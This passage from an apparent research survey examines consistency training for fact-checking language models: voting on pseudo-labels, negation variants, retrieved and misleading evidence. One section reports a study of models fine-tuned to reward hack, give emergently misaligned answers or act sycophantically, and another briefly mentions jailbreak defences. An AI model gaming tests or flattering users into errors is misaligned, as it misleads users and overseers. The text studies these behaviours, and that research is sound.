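| 70% | Half occur on claims that every wording gets wrong | 81% | 85% |
| 70% | All wordings make the same mistakes | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | Independently | 32% | 21% |

When the model is usually wrong, voting makes the labels worse, and adding votes or requiring more agreement makes them worse still. If we keep only the claims on which all five answers agree, almost 99 per cent of the labels will be right for the model with 70 per cent accuracy, but only 12 per cent will be right for the model with 40 per cent accuracy.

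A third label changes this because wrong answers can then differ. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two labels, five independent answers give a correct majority on 32 per cent of claims, a wrong majority on 33 per cent and no majority on the rest. Discarding the claims without a majority leaves labels that are 49 per cent correct, up from 40 per cent.

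In practice, a model's mistakes across variants of a claim are rarely independent. In the robot experiment described earlier, a vote over three paraphrases was not clearly better than a single paraphrase. A fact-checker can't tell from the votes alone which row of the table applies, and would need gold labels for a sample of claims to find out.

### ProToCo without gold labels

Zeng and Gao also tested ProToCo without gold labels. They drew 30 claims for each label from each dataset and removed the labels. At every training step, the model's current answer to a claim determined the labels of its three variants, without a vote among several answers. These labels could therefore change during training, and they suggest that training on the variants can lead the model to revise its answer to the original claim.

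The next table compares the results with those of T-Few, the same model before any training on variants. The last column shows ProToCo's score with one labelled claim for each of the three labels.

| Dataset | T-Few, F1 | ProToCo, 90 unlabelled claims | ProToCo, 3 labelled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFACT | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.342 |
| FEVER | 0.433 | 0.479 | 0.774 |
| VitaminC | 0.400 | 0.386 | 0.439 |

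The rise on FEVER is much larger than the variation between the four random draws. The rise on SciFACT is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The fall on VitaminC is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because the scores varied so little between draws. Three gold labels raised the FEVER score far more than 90 unlabelled claims did. Zeng and Gao had also used the gold labels to draw equal numbers of each kind of claim for the unlabelled sets, an advantage that real unlabelled sets would lack.

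They suggest that performance fell on VitaminC because it contains pairs of nearly identical evidence. They doubt that consistency training can teach a model to tell these apart without labels or earlier training on similar data. ProToCo's variants change only the claim, so the model gets no practice at distinguishing similar pieces of evidence.

That would explain why the score didn't rise, but it doesn't fully explain why it fell. The same variants with correct labels did not lower the score on VitaminC, so wrong labels may have caused some of the drop. A model that overlooks the difference between two pieces of evidence will give both the same answer, so at least one of its labels is wrong, and the rules copy the wrong label to the variants.

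Other results fit this account less well. Unlabelled training seemed to help on SciFACT, where T-Few's starting score was lowest, so poor labels alone don't predict where the method fails. In the experiment with altered numbers, training on changed claims made a model much worse at VitaminC's evidence pairs even though the labels were correct.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking the model's own labels against the gold labels that Zeng and Gao removed, then repeating the training with only the model's labels that match. Zeng and Gao do not report such a test, though they acknowledge that inaccurate labels may have affected the training.

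### Checking statements against each other

Deductive Closure Training checks a model's judgements for contradictions before using them as labels. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-2-7B, now an old model, in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Without gold labels, the method has four steps.

1. The model writes a set of "seed" statements.
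2. For each seed, it writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
3. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true. A program then picks the most probable combination of labels that breaks no rule. If a seed is true, everything it implies must be true and everything it contradicts must be false. If the seed is false, the other statements can be either.
4. The model trains on the chosen labels.

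One seed in the paper is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". Suppose the model gives this a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.2 to an implied statement, "The UK is famous for country music", and 0.9 to a contradictory one, "Country music originated in the United States". If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradictory one false, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the most probable combination has the implied statement false and the contradictory one true, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore labels the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

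Akyürek and colleagues tested the trained model on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. The model had to classify each claim as true or false without being given any evidence.

| Training | Generated statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, only examples in the prompt | n/a | 71.7% |
| Seeds alone | 93 | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 586 | 83.5% |
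| The same, without the consistency check | 586 | 77.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 gold-labelled claims | n/a | 77.2% |

The consistency check added six percentage points. It's less certain that the implications and contradictions helped, because the difference between 80.0 and 83.5 per cent is not statistically significant over three runs. Simply training on seeds that the model considered likely to be true produced most of the gain.

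They also used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite labels, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Training reduced the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent. The published figures imply that the share in which it rejected both rose from 18.4 to 27.6 per cent, so part of the improvement came from the model saying "false" more often. As with the two proposed capitals of Vietnam, rejecting both claims is a mistake because one of them is true, but the two answers don't contradict each other.

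In the same results, however, the share of pairs with both answers wrong fell from 10.4 to 3.6 per cent, so consistency training without gold labels does not necessarily make mistakes coincide.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method helps with a question under two conditions. The model must usually be right about the seeds, and seeing a correct seed must make it more likely to answer the related question correctly. If 80 per cent of the relevant seeds are correct and the model currently answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, a correct seed has to raise that to at least 75 per cent. Since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the model would then do no worse than before, even if every wrong seed led to a wrong answer.

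The first condition is easier to meet when the model chooses the seeds, because it will tend to write about familiar facts. A fact-checker has to judge other people's claims, often because they are disputed. The model may be wrong about many of these claims and about the statements it would use to check them.

### Averages and majorities

Other methods compare a model's answers to the same question in different formats. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) introduced *swarm distillation*, which picks two prompts for the same input and trains the model to make its answer probabilities under one prompt resemble those under the other. Any prompt can provide the target for any other.

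This raised the accuracy of T0-3B, the model from which T-Few was developed, on 9 of 11 datasets when the answers from all prompts were combined. On RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, the gain was about 10 points. The method also beat ordinary self-distillation on 9 datasets, by up to 10.3 points, which suggests that comparing prompts helped more than just training on the model's own output.

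Later tests were less favourable. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), swarm distillation made performance more consistent across prompts but lower overall. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Flip-Flop Consistency*. They prove that swarm distillation pulls the model's probabilities for each prompt towards the average over all prompts, including those the model handles badly.

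Averaging a model's probabilities can also produce a different label from a majority vote. If a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.55 under three wordings and 0.05 under two, most of its answers are "supported", but the average probability is 0.35. Training on the average would teach it to answer "refuted" under all five. That could be the right answer if the model has good reason to be more confident under the two wordings where it already answers "refuted".

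Flip-Flop Consistency uses the majority instead. Hejabi and colleagues presented it at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

1. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 formats, depending on the dataset.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, their label becomes the pseudo-label. If there is no such majority, the method skips the question.
3. The model trains to give the pseudo-label in every format.
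4. An extra loss pulls the less confident and dissenting formats towards the average of the most confident formats in the majority.

In tests with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets, the method raised agreement between formats by an average of 11.62 percentage points and F1 by an average of 8.94 points. F1 also varied less between formats, with its standard deviation falling by 3.29 points. In the same tests, swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.38 points and raised F1 by 1.40 points.

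Most of the improvement came from the vote. Without the extra loss in step 4, agreement rose by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between datasets, as this selection shows.

| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9% | 77.0% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3% | 78.9% |
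| ANLI, round 3 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| RTE | 77.9 | 81.6 | 85.1% | 93.4% |
| CB | 31.7 | 31.8 | 46.7% | 50.3% |
| WiC | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0% | 87.0% |

HellaSwag alone accounts for more than a third of the average gain in F1. Without it, the average would be 6.3 points.

ANLI, RTE and CB are closest to claim verification, because the model has to decide whether one text implies another. On the third and hardest round of ANLI, agreement rose by 16 points but F1 by only 5. If accuracy was close to F1, then after training at least a third of the pairs of answers agreed on a wrong label.

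On CB, WiC and a third dataset, WSC, agreement rose slightly but F1 did not meaningfully improve. Hejabi and colleagues say that the majority answer is unreliable where the model starts out weak and its scores vary widely between formats. On WiC, an F1 of 11.5 alongside 85 per cent agreement suggests that the model gave nearly the same answer to every question, which a majority vote can't correct.

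Skipping questions without a majority answer keeps some of the worst labels out of training. But as Hejabi and colleagues acknowledge, it also removes the questions the model answers least consistently, so the model learns mainly from easier ones. The rule has little effect in a yes/no task, where an odd number of answers always produces a majority. It matters more in claim verification, which has three labels, so five answers can split two, two and one.

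The transfer tests are more surprising than the main result. Hejabi and colleagues trained on each of eight datasets and tested on the other ten, which gives 80 combinations. F1 rose in 74 of them and agreement in 64. The average gains were 7.61 points for F1 and 7.49 for agreement. The researchers didn't train on CB, WSC or WiC because the method had done poorly on them, so these averages describe transfer from datasets on which it had already worked.

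Training on COPA, just 300 questions about causes and effects, raised F1 on ten other datasets by 11.8 points on average. The model probably learned to choose among the options whatever the format of the prompt, since so few questions seem unlikely to teach the facts or reasoning those datasets require. That would also explain why the method usually helped with formats that were not in the training data. This skill is useful, but a model that already handles prompts well would gain less from learning it.

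The method also uses some gold labels. Hejabi and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by its F1 on up to 1,000 labelled validation examples per dataset. This protects against collapse, because a collapsed model would score badly. But someone with that many labelled claims could also train on them directly.

### When the stable answer is the wrong one

If a model makes the same mistake however a question is worded, a vote among its answers will select that mistake, and training on the result may make it more common. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested this with bad behaviour instead of factual mistakes. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways.

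- *Reward hacking*: the model satisfies the test without doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only for the test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment*: after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects too.
- *Spurious correlation*: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- *Sycophancy*: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

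These models then labelled new prompts and trained on their own labels. Africa and Mani compared five ways to choose a label. The model could keep the most probable of three responses, let another model pick from three, keep a response only if it matched one in a different format, revise a first draft, or score its own response. They also tested two methods, described below, that directly match the model's behaviour on two versions of a prompt. They count 602 runs, although the runs in their tests of the four failures add up to 682.

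In the next table, a "fall" means that the bad behaviour became less common. The last three columns give average changes in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Rate before | Runs with a fall, all seven methods | Plain self-training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −7.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −0.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | +1.2 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
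| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | −0.7 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training mostly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse in about three quarters of the runs. Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how stable the behaviour is. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward-hacking responses varied widely. When Africa and Mani compared labels from a small and a large model, the models' probabilities differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

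The control experiment used plain self-training, in which the model trains on its most likely response to each prompt, with no comparison or selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent, as often as most of the consistency methods did. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text, whether or not anyone has checked it for consistency.

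Plain self-training, the control, left sycophancy almost unchanged on average, while four of the five labelling methods increased it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising responses contributes to the increase. The evidence is modest. Only one method, which kept responses that matched in another format, differed significantly from the control. This method is also the most similar to checking a claim against its variants. Randomness could be part of the cause, because most of the methods added it when generating responses and the control did not.

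Another of their results makes selection a less obvious explanation. Choosing the highest-scoring response increases bad behaviour only if high-scoring responses show more of it. In most of their tests, high- and low-scoring responses differed by less than 10 points in their rate of bad behaviour. Letting the model choose from more responses had no consistent effect.

The results also depend on the model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in an 8-billion-parameter Llama without instruction training, but fell by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs with the 70-billion-parameter versions, by 23 points on average, though these runs used only one random starting point per setting. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, so the comparison does not remove the behaviour.

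### Why earlier work found less sycophancy

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT) reduced sycophancy in earlier research. BCT adds a user's opinion to a prompt, such as a wrong answer to a math problem, and trains the model to respond as it did to the original prompt. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others, without gold labels.

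Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce matching internal signals for the two prompts, rather than matching responses. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that BCT protected better than ACT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. ACT had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

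Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to how the models behaved before training. The earlier work used ordinary models, whose responses to plain prompts are usually not sycophantic, so training taught them to respond the same way to biased prompts. Their own models were already sycophantic, and they argue that even the responses to plain prompts were often sycophantic.

This makes sense in general but doesn't fit their own example well. The plain prompt there asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and doesn't include a user's answer for the model to agree with.

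Another possible explanation is that the training damaged the models. In one table in the paper's appendix, the models trained with ACT and BCT score 28 and 26 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. The models trained with the other five methods score about 52 per cent. A model that can no longer do mathematics can't correct a user's mistakes in it, and one that can no longer write code may stop cheating on coding tests. Other tables in the appendix are hard to reconcile with these scores, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

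BCT's useful idea for claim verification is to take the label from the version of the question that the model handles best. If a model judges plain claims well but makes mistakes when "it is false that" is added, its answer to the plain claim is the better source for the label. This requires knowing which version is better, and there may not be a neutral one. The 2024 paper gives the order of answer options as an example, because every multiple-choice question must list its options in some order.

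### Variants that change the meaning

A variant can get the wrong label even when the model is right about the original claim. If the model correctly rejects "Every bird can fly" and a program wrongly uses "No bird can fly" as its negation, the rules will label the second sentence true.

Suppose a share f of the variants is faulty in a way that reverses the correct yes/no answer, and the model is right about a share a of the original claims. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the share of correct variant labels is

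a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

The second part counts the cases in which two mistakes cancel out. If 10 per cent of the variants are faulty, the share of correct labels falls from 100 to 90 per cent with gold labels, but only from 70 to 66 per cent with a model that is right 70 per cent of the time. Faulty variants therefore do more damage, relative to what training could have achieved, when the original labels are good.

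A majority vote only partly solves the problem of mislabeled paraphrases. If one of five supposed paraphrases has a different meaning, the other four will usually determine the majority answer. Flip-Flop Consistency then trains the model to give that answer to all five, including the one for which it is wrong, so the model learns to ignore a difference in meaning that changes the correct answer.

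Deductive Closure Training shows how much screening can help. Its "implications" are often plausible but not strictly implied by the seed. In the earlier example, the statement about the UK's fame doesn't strictly follow, because a country could be the birthplace of country music without being famous for it. Akyürek and colleagues therefore tried an optional step in which the model checks whether each statement follows from the seed or contradicts it, and discards those for which the result is uncertain.

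One experiment started from claims related to the unlabelled test questions. Training on these claims alone gave an accuracy of 84.5 per cent. Adding unchecked implications and contradictions lowered it to 80.3 per cent. With the check, which reduced 28,711 statements to 14,342, accuracy was 85.5 per cent. In the smaller experiment that began with the model's own seeds, the check also removed almost half of the statements, but accuracy hardly changed, rising from 83.5 to 83.7 per cent.

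These numbers don't mean that half of the statements were faulty, because the same model wrote and judged them. It may have discarded good statements and kept bad ones that fitted its own misunderstandings.

Negations are hard to generate well because a sentence can contain a negative word without negating the original. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) used a model based on GPT-2 to fill blanks in a sentence with negative phrases. From "They were cooking dinner and serving it to their guests", the model produced "They didn't care for cooking dinner and serving it to their guests". Both sentences could be true, since people often cook without enjoying it.

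Their filter removes duplicates and sentences that differ too much from the original, then uses another model to look for negative words. The sentence about not caring for cooking would pass all these checks. They score the output for similarity, variety, grammar and fluency, none of which measures whether a sentence has the opposite truth value. They acknowledge that some output is still meaningless. They also acknowledge that a negation may keep or reverse the label depending on the task, so the new sentences need accurate labels of their own.

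Two tests described earlier come closest to measuring error rates. In one, agreement among reviewers of screened factual questions was 92 to 98 per cent. In the other, one researcher judged that about a third of the robot's paraphrased instructions had changed the task. Neither figure covers negations of claims, and the two differ so much that a rate from one project is a poor guide to another.

Fixed templates avoid most of the problem. ProToCo's "it is false that" negates almost any claim correctly, but it gives the model practice with only one form of negation. Generated variants cover more of the language people use. Anyone who trains on them can estimate the fault rate by checking a random sample by hand. If 20 of 200 sampled variants are faulty, the true rate is probably between 6 and 14 per cent.

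## Do the gains survive noisy or incomplete evidence?

Nobody has shown that the gains from consistency training survive noisy or incomplete evidence. Consistency training for claim verification has mostly used evidence that people selected. No published study appears to have trained a verifier on paraphrases and negations, then compared its results on this gold evidence and on the flawed evidence that a search returns. Related experiments suggest that the gains can survive some irrelevant text, but that consistency gives little protection against missing or misleading evidence.

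Zeng and Gao used gold evidence for all their supported and refuted claims. They acknowledge that retrieved evidence can be noisy and incomplete, but leave that problem to further study. Their "not enough information" claims give a small hint of how the method handles poor evidence. On FEVER, these claims came with random Wikipedia sentences. On SciFACT, each came with the sentence from a cited abstract that shared the most distinctive words with the claim, which is closer to what an unsuccessful search returns. ProToCo's gain was largest on SciFACT, so the method can work when the insufficient evidence looks relevant. But the F1 score averages three labels, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at recognising insufficient evidence.

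Ghosh and colleagues came closest to a test with retrieved evidence. They trained Gemma-2B on FEVER claims and handwritten negations, and for each claim they gave it the five most similar claims a search could find as evidence. Accuracy still rose sharply, so the gain did not depend on gold evidence. But some FEVER claims are false, and they don't report how many of the retrieved claims were false or irrelevant, or whether a claim and its negation got the same five. Without a comparison with gold evidence, we can't tell how much the retrieved claims helped or hurt.

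*Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (November 2026) trains a model to judge claims against a document. It creates paraphrases by translating the document and claim into another language and back. Training pulls the model's representations of the two versions together and pushes apart those of claims about the same document that have opposite labels. This teaches the model to distinguish claims when the evidence is fixed, which is a different skill from handling poor search results.

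### Irrelevant, missing and misleading evidence

Suppose a museum's website correctly says that the museum is open every day. The claim is "The museum is open on Mondays", and its negation is "The museum is not open on Mondays". The table shows how different evidence changes the correct labels.

| What the model reads | Correct label for the claim | Correct label for the negation |
|---|---|---|
| The website | Supported | Refuted |
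| The website and an irrelevant page about the museum's café | Supported | Refuted |
| Only a page of ticket prices, so the opening days are missing | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Only an outdated guide that says the museum closes on Mondays | Refuted | Supported |

In the last row, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will be wrong about the museum because the evidence is false. If the model reads both the website and the guide, its evidence is contradictory, and none of the three labels fits well.

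When a claim and its variants share the same evidence, a flaw in the evidence usually affects them all. A model that reads only the guide will reject the claim and every paraphrase of it, and accept the negation, so its answers will be consistent but wrong. The same can happen if it mistakes the café's opening days for the museum's, or if it ignores the page of ticket prices and answers from memory. Consistency training has nothing to correct because the answers don't conflict, and if the model labels its own training data, it will give every variant a wrong label.

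### When each variant gets its own search

Many systems use the wording of a claim to search for evidence, so they may find different passages for a claim and its negation. A search for the museum claim might return the website, while a search for its negation returns the guide. The model should answer "supported" both times. These verdicts contradict each other, but each is correct for its own evidence, so the logical rules for variants apply only when the evidence is the same.

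Such a contradiction can be a useful warning. Suppose searches return misleading evidence for 10 per cent of statements, and the model always follows the evidence. If a claim and its negation share one search, the verdicts never contradict each other, and both are wrong in 10 per cent of pairs. If each has its own search and the failures are independent, the verdicts contradict each other in 18 per cent of pairs, and both are wrong in only 1 per cent. Real searches overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. But training a model to give compatible answers regardless of what each search returns could remove this warning.

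*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) deliberately uses separate searches for a claim and a generated negation of it, looking in Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for passages on both sides. Its negations would be unsafe for a consistency test, though. It turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which is the same claim in other words. This may do no harm in a search, but a program that gave the two sentences opposite labels would be wrong.

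The clearest measurements of how separate searches affect consistency come from question answering. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each paraphrase of a question. On average, two paraphrases shared roughly two to three and a half passages, depending on the dataset. Averaged over six datasets, Llama-3.1-8B gave equivalent answers to 62 per cent of paraphrase pairs when each paraphrase came with its own passages, and to 75 per cent when all the paraphrases of a question came with the same ones. Differences in the retrieved passages therefore accounted for about a third of the inconsistency.

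The paper also introduces Con-RAG, a training method that rewards an answer for sharing words with the answers to other paraphrases. In the tests below, it also rewarded correct answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs whose answers another language model judged equivalent, and the percentage of original questions with exactly correct answers.

| Dataset | Separate searches, before | Separate searches, after | Same passages, before | Same passages, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
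|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 93.0 | 56 | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 88.2 | 37 | 45 |
| 2Wiki | 65.5 | 77.8 | 76.4 | 95.5 | 28 | 39 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 | 72.3 | 69.7 | 92.7 | 8 | 23 |

This shows that consistency training can work with retrieved evidence. The model was still affected by differences in that evidence, even though each paraphrase had its own search during training. The gap between separate searches and shared passages almost disappeared on TriviaQA, stayed about the same on MuSiQue and grew on the other two datasets.

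Many of the consistent answers were wrong. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, only 25 per cent of the trained model's responses contained the correct answer. If it did about as well on the paraphrases, at least 47 per cent of pairs agreed on a wrong answer.

The reward for agreement seemed to help accuracy. In a test with Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA, rewarding only correct answers gave 54 per cent accuracy, rewarding only agreement gave 51.5 per cent, and rewarding both gave 60 per cent. None of these experiments included negations or a "not enough information" label, so they don't show whether a fact-checker trained this way would detect that a search had failed.

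### Irrelevant facts and other ways to search

Ghosh and colleagues also shortened the list of facts given to their models from about 1,000 tokens to 200, keeping the facts that seemed most relevant. The next table gives the results for Gemma-2B on the Freebase graph.

| Statements | Tokens of facts | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
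| Single facts | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Single facts | 200 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Joined by "and" | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Joined by "and" | 200 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Joined by "or" | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Joined by "or" | 200 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Training improved accuracy with both the long and the short lists, so the gain survives a good deal of irrelevant material, though that material still lowered accuracy. On statements joined by "and", the trained model was wrong 17 per cent of the time with the long lists and 2 per cent with the short ones. Training improved accuracy on these statements by far more than that 15-point difference with either length.

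The gains also held when the search method changed. Llama2-7B was trained on facts found by following links in the graph. Ghosh and colleagues then tested it with two methods that choose facts by similarity of meaning. Its accuracy was 0.96 and 0.98 with these methods and 0.97 with the original, and its consistency was between 0.92 and 0.96 with all three.

These tests don't measure how models handle missing evidence, because a fact counts as true only if it is on the list. If the search misses a true fact, the model is scored as correct for answering "no". The lists also come from curated databases and contain no planted falsehoods.

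### The label should change when the evidence does

A reliable verifier must also change its answer when the evidence changes. VitaminC tests this with pairs of nearly identical passages, each drawn from a Wikipedia revision that altered a fact. For example, a revision might change the number of league titles a club has won from four to five.

| Evidence | "The club has won five league titles" | "The club has not won five league titles" |
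|---|---|---|
| "The club has won four league titles" | Refuted | Supported |
| "The club has won five league titles" | Supported | Refuted |

Tests of claim variants compare answers within a row, while VitaminC compares them within a column. A model that ignores the evidence, always accepting the claim and rejecting its negation, is consistent in both rows but wrong in half of the cells, and it fails both columns. Training a model to answer variants consistently therefore doesn't teach it to read the evidence.

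ProToCo's variants all stay within one row. Zeng and Gao point out that their small training sets were unlikely to include contrasting passages by chance. If each supported example has one partner among the 71,108 refuted examples in the training data, a set of four supported and four refuted examples would include a matching pair in about one of every 4,400 draws. Zeng and Gao suggest using more examples or starting from a model already trained on contrasting passages. Aarnes and Setty's results support the second idea. Training on altered claims alone made their model worse at VitaminC's pairs, and adding the pairs to the training data fixed this.

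A model can also be accurate without depending much on its evidence. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a model labelled 81 per cent of FEVER claims correctly. But when the evidence was swapped, a classifier using only the model's internal signals for the evidence followed the new evidence in about 46 per cent of cases and kept the original label in about 23 per cent.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when evidence is removed. A model labels a claim and cites the sentences that justify the label. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this up to four times. A model that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once nothing relevant remains. The next table, calculated from the paper's published scores, shows how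 often Llama-3.1-8B gave the original correct label to FEVER claims.

| Training | All the evidence present | After the first deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 46.7% |
| Gold evidence only | 96.2% | 85.8% |
| Gold evidence, plus copies with the evidence deleted | 95.7% | 0.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less sensitive to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to knowledge that models memorised earlier. But they had excluded all "not enough information" claims from the fine-tuning data, so a simpler explanation for the second row is that the model learned to use only the other two labels. ProToCo might be less affected because its training included all three. Some of the insensitivity could also be justified if other sentences in the document still supported the claim, but the score had hardly changed even after the fourth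 deletion.

Training on the copies with deleted evidence fixed the problem directly, and the improvement carried over to scientific, climate and Covid claims. However, when all the evidence was present, accuracy on the climate claims was lower, at 74.9 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues did not test negations. A model that answers from memory could accept a claim and reject its negation with no evidence for either, so a consistency test would not have detected the failure.

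Better evidence doesn't always improve verdicts much either. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested four fixed verifiers with evidence from two retrieval systems, using 7,890 claims from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes evidence from tables. The better system found a complete set of evidence for 55.1 per cent of claims, and the other for 43.2 per cent. With the better system's evidence, the verifiers' accuracy rose by only 1.96 points, from 68.1 to 70.1 per cent.

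A stricter score, which requires both a correct label and complete evidence, rose by 9.61 points. Attaching the better evidence to the old answers raised it by 7.92 points, so most of the gain required no change in the answers. Evaluations of consistency training combined with a new search system should therefore report accuracy separately. The verifiers could process at most eight pieces of evidence and may have missed the new material, so the small change in accuracy doesn't prove that they didn't use their evidence. They never output "not enough information". Chen and Li did not test claim variants.

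### When the evidence is false

*DRNoise* (2026) measures the effect of a single misleading document on research agents, systems that search a collection of documents over many steps. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the answer, Brindle Components, but no single document states it. The researchers then add a short trade article that names another supplier, but leave all the true records in place.

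| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents often found true records and still gave the false answer. Telling them to verify their findings helped only partly. The tasks make the false answer unusually easy to accept, because it is stated directly while the true answer has to be pieced together.

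That may explain why *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found much less harm. Models given both correct and conflicting evidence were about as confident and accurate as they were with gold evidence alone. The correct evidence offset the conflicting evidence, perhaps because it was just as easy to use.

Neither study tested variants or consistency training. But an agent that trusts the trade article would probably accept "Brindle Components did not meet both conditions" as readily as it rejects the opposite claim. Training it to give compatible answers would not make it check the delivery records. A separate search for the negation would help only if it found those records, and it might well return the same article.

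### Probabilities and the order of evidence

Even correct evidence doesn't reliably make a model's answers more coherent. In October 2026, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* tested three small models on 24 artificial situations, such as a box that contains either a red or a blue token. When Qwen and Llama were shown an exact record of the outcome, their probabilities for the two opposites added up to closer to one, but Gemma's sum moved further from one. Qwen's result depended on which situations were included, since on a subset of six its probabilities were less coherent with evidence than without it.

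The same paper used 48 real claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, with negations written for the test. Averaged over prompts with and without evidence, Qwen's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.35 when the claim was true and 1.02 when it was false. The average for false claims was close to one because sums above and below one cancelled out. Those sums differed from one by an average of 0.29.

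The prompts also gave the model a starting probability and the opinions of other simulated people, which could explain some of the incoherence. None of the models had consistency training, so the experiment shows only that different models would have different problems at the start of training with visible evidence. It doesn't show whether the training would fix them. The experiment also didn't test deliberately false evidence.

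In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in certain cells, followed by up to 16 experimental results, and had them state a probability after each result. The probabilities depended on the order of the results and changed more than the results justified.

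Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reward for accurate probabilities, which brought the size of its changes close to what the results justified. They trained it to judge single hypotheses, not to give compatible answers to variants, so it remains unclear whether consistency training would reduce order effects. Because of these effects, an automated fact-checker could reach conflicting verdicts when two searches return the same passages in a different order. It can avoid this by pooling the passages from all its searches and presenting them in the same order for every variant.
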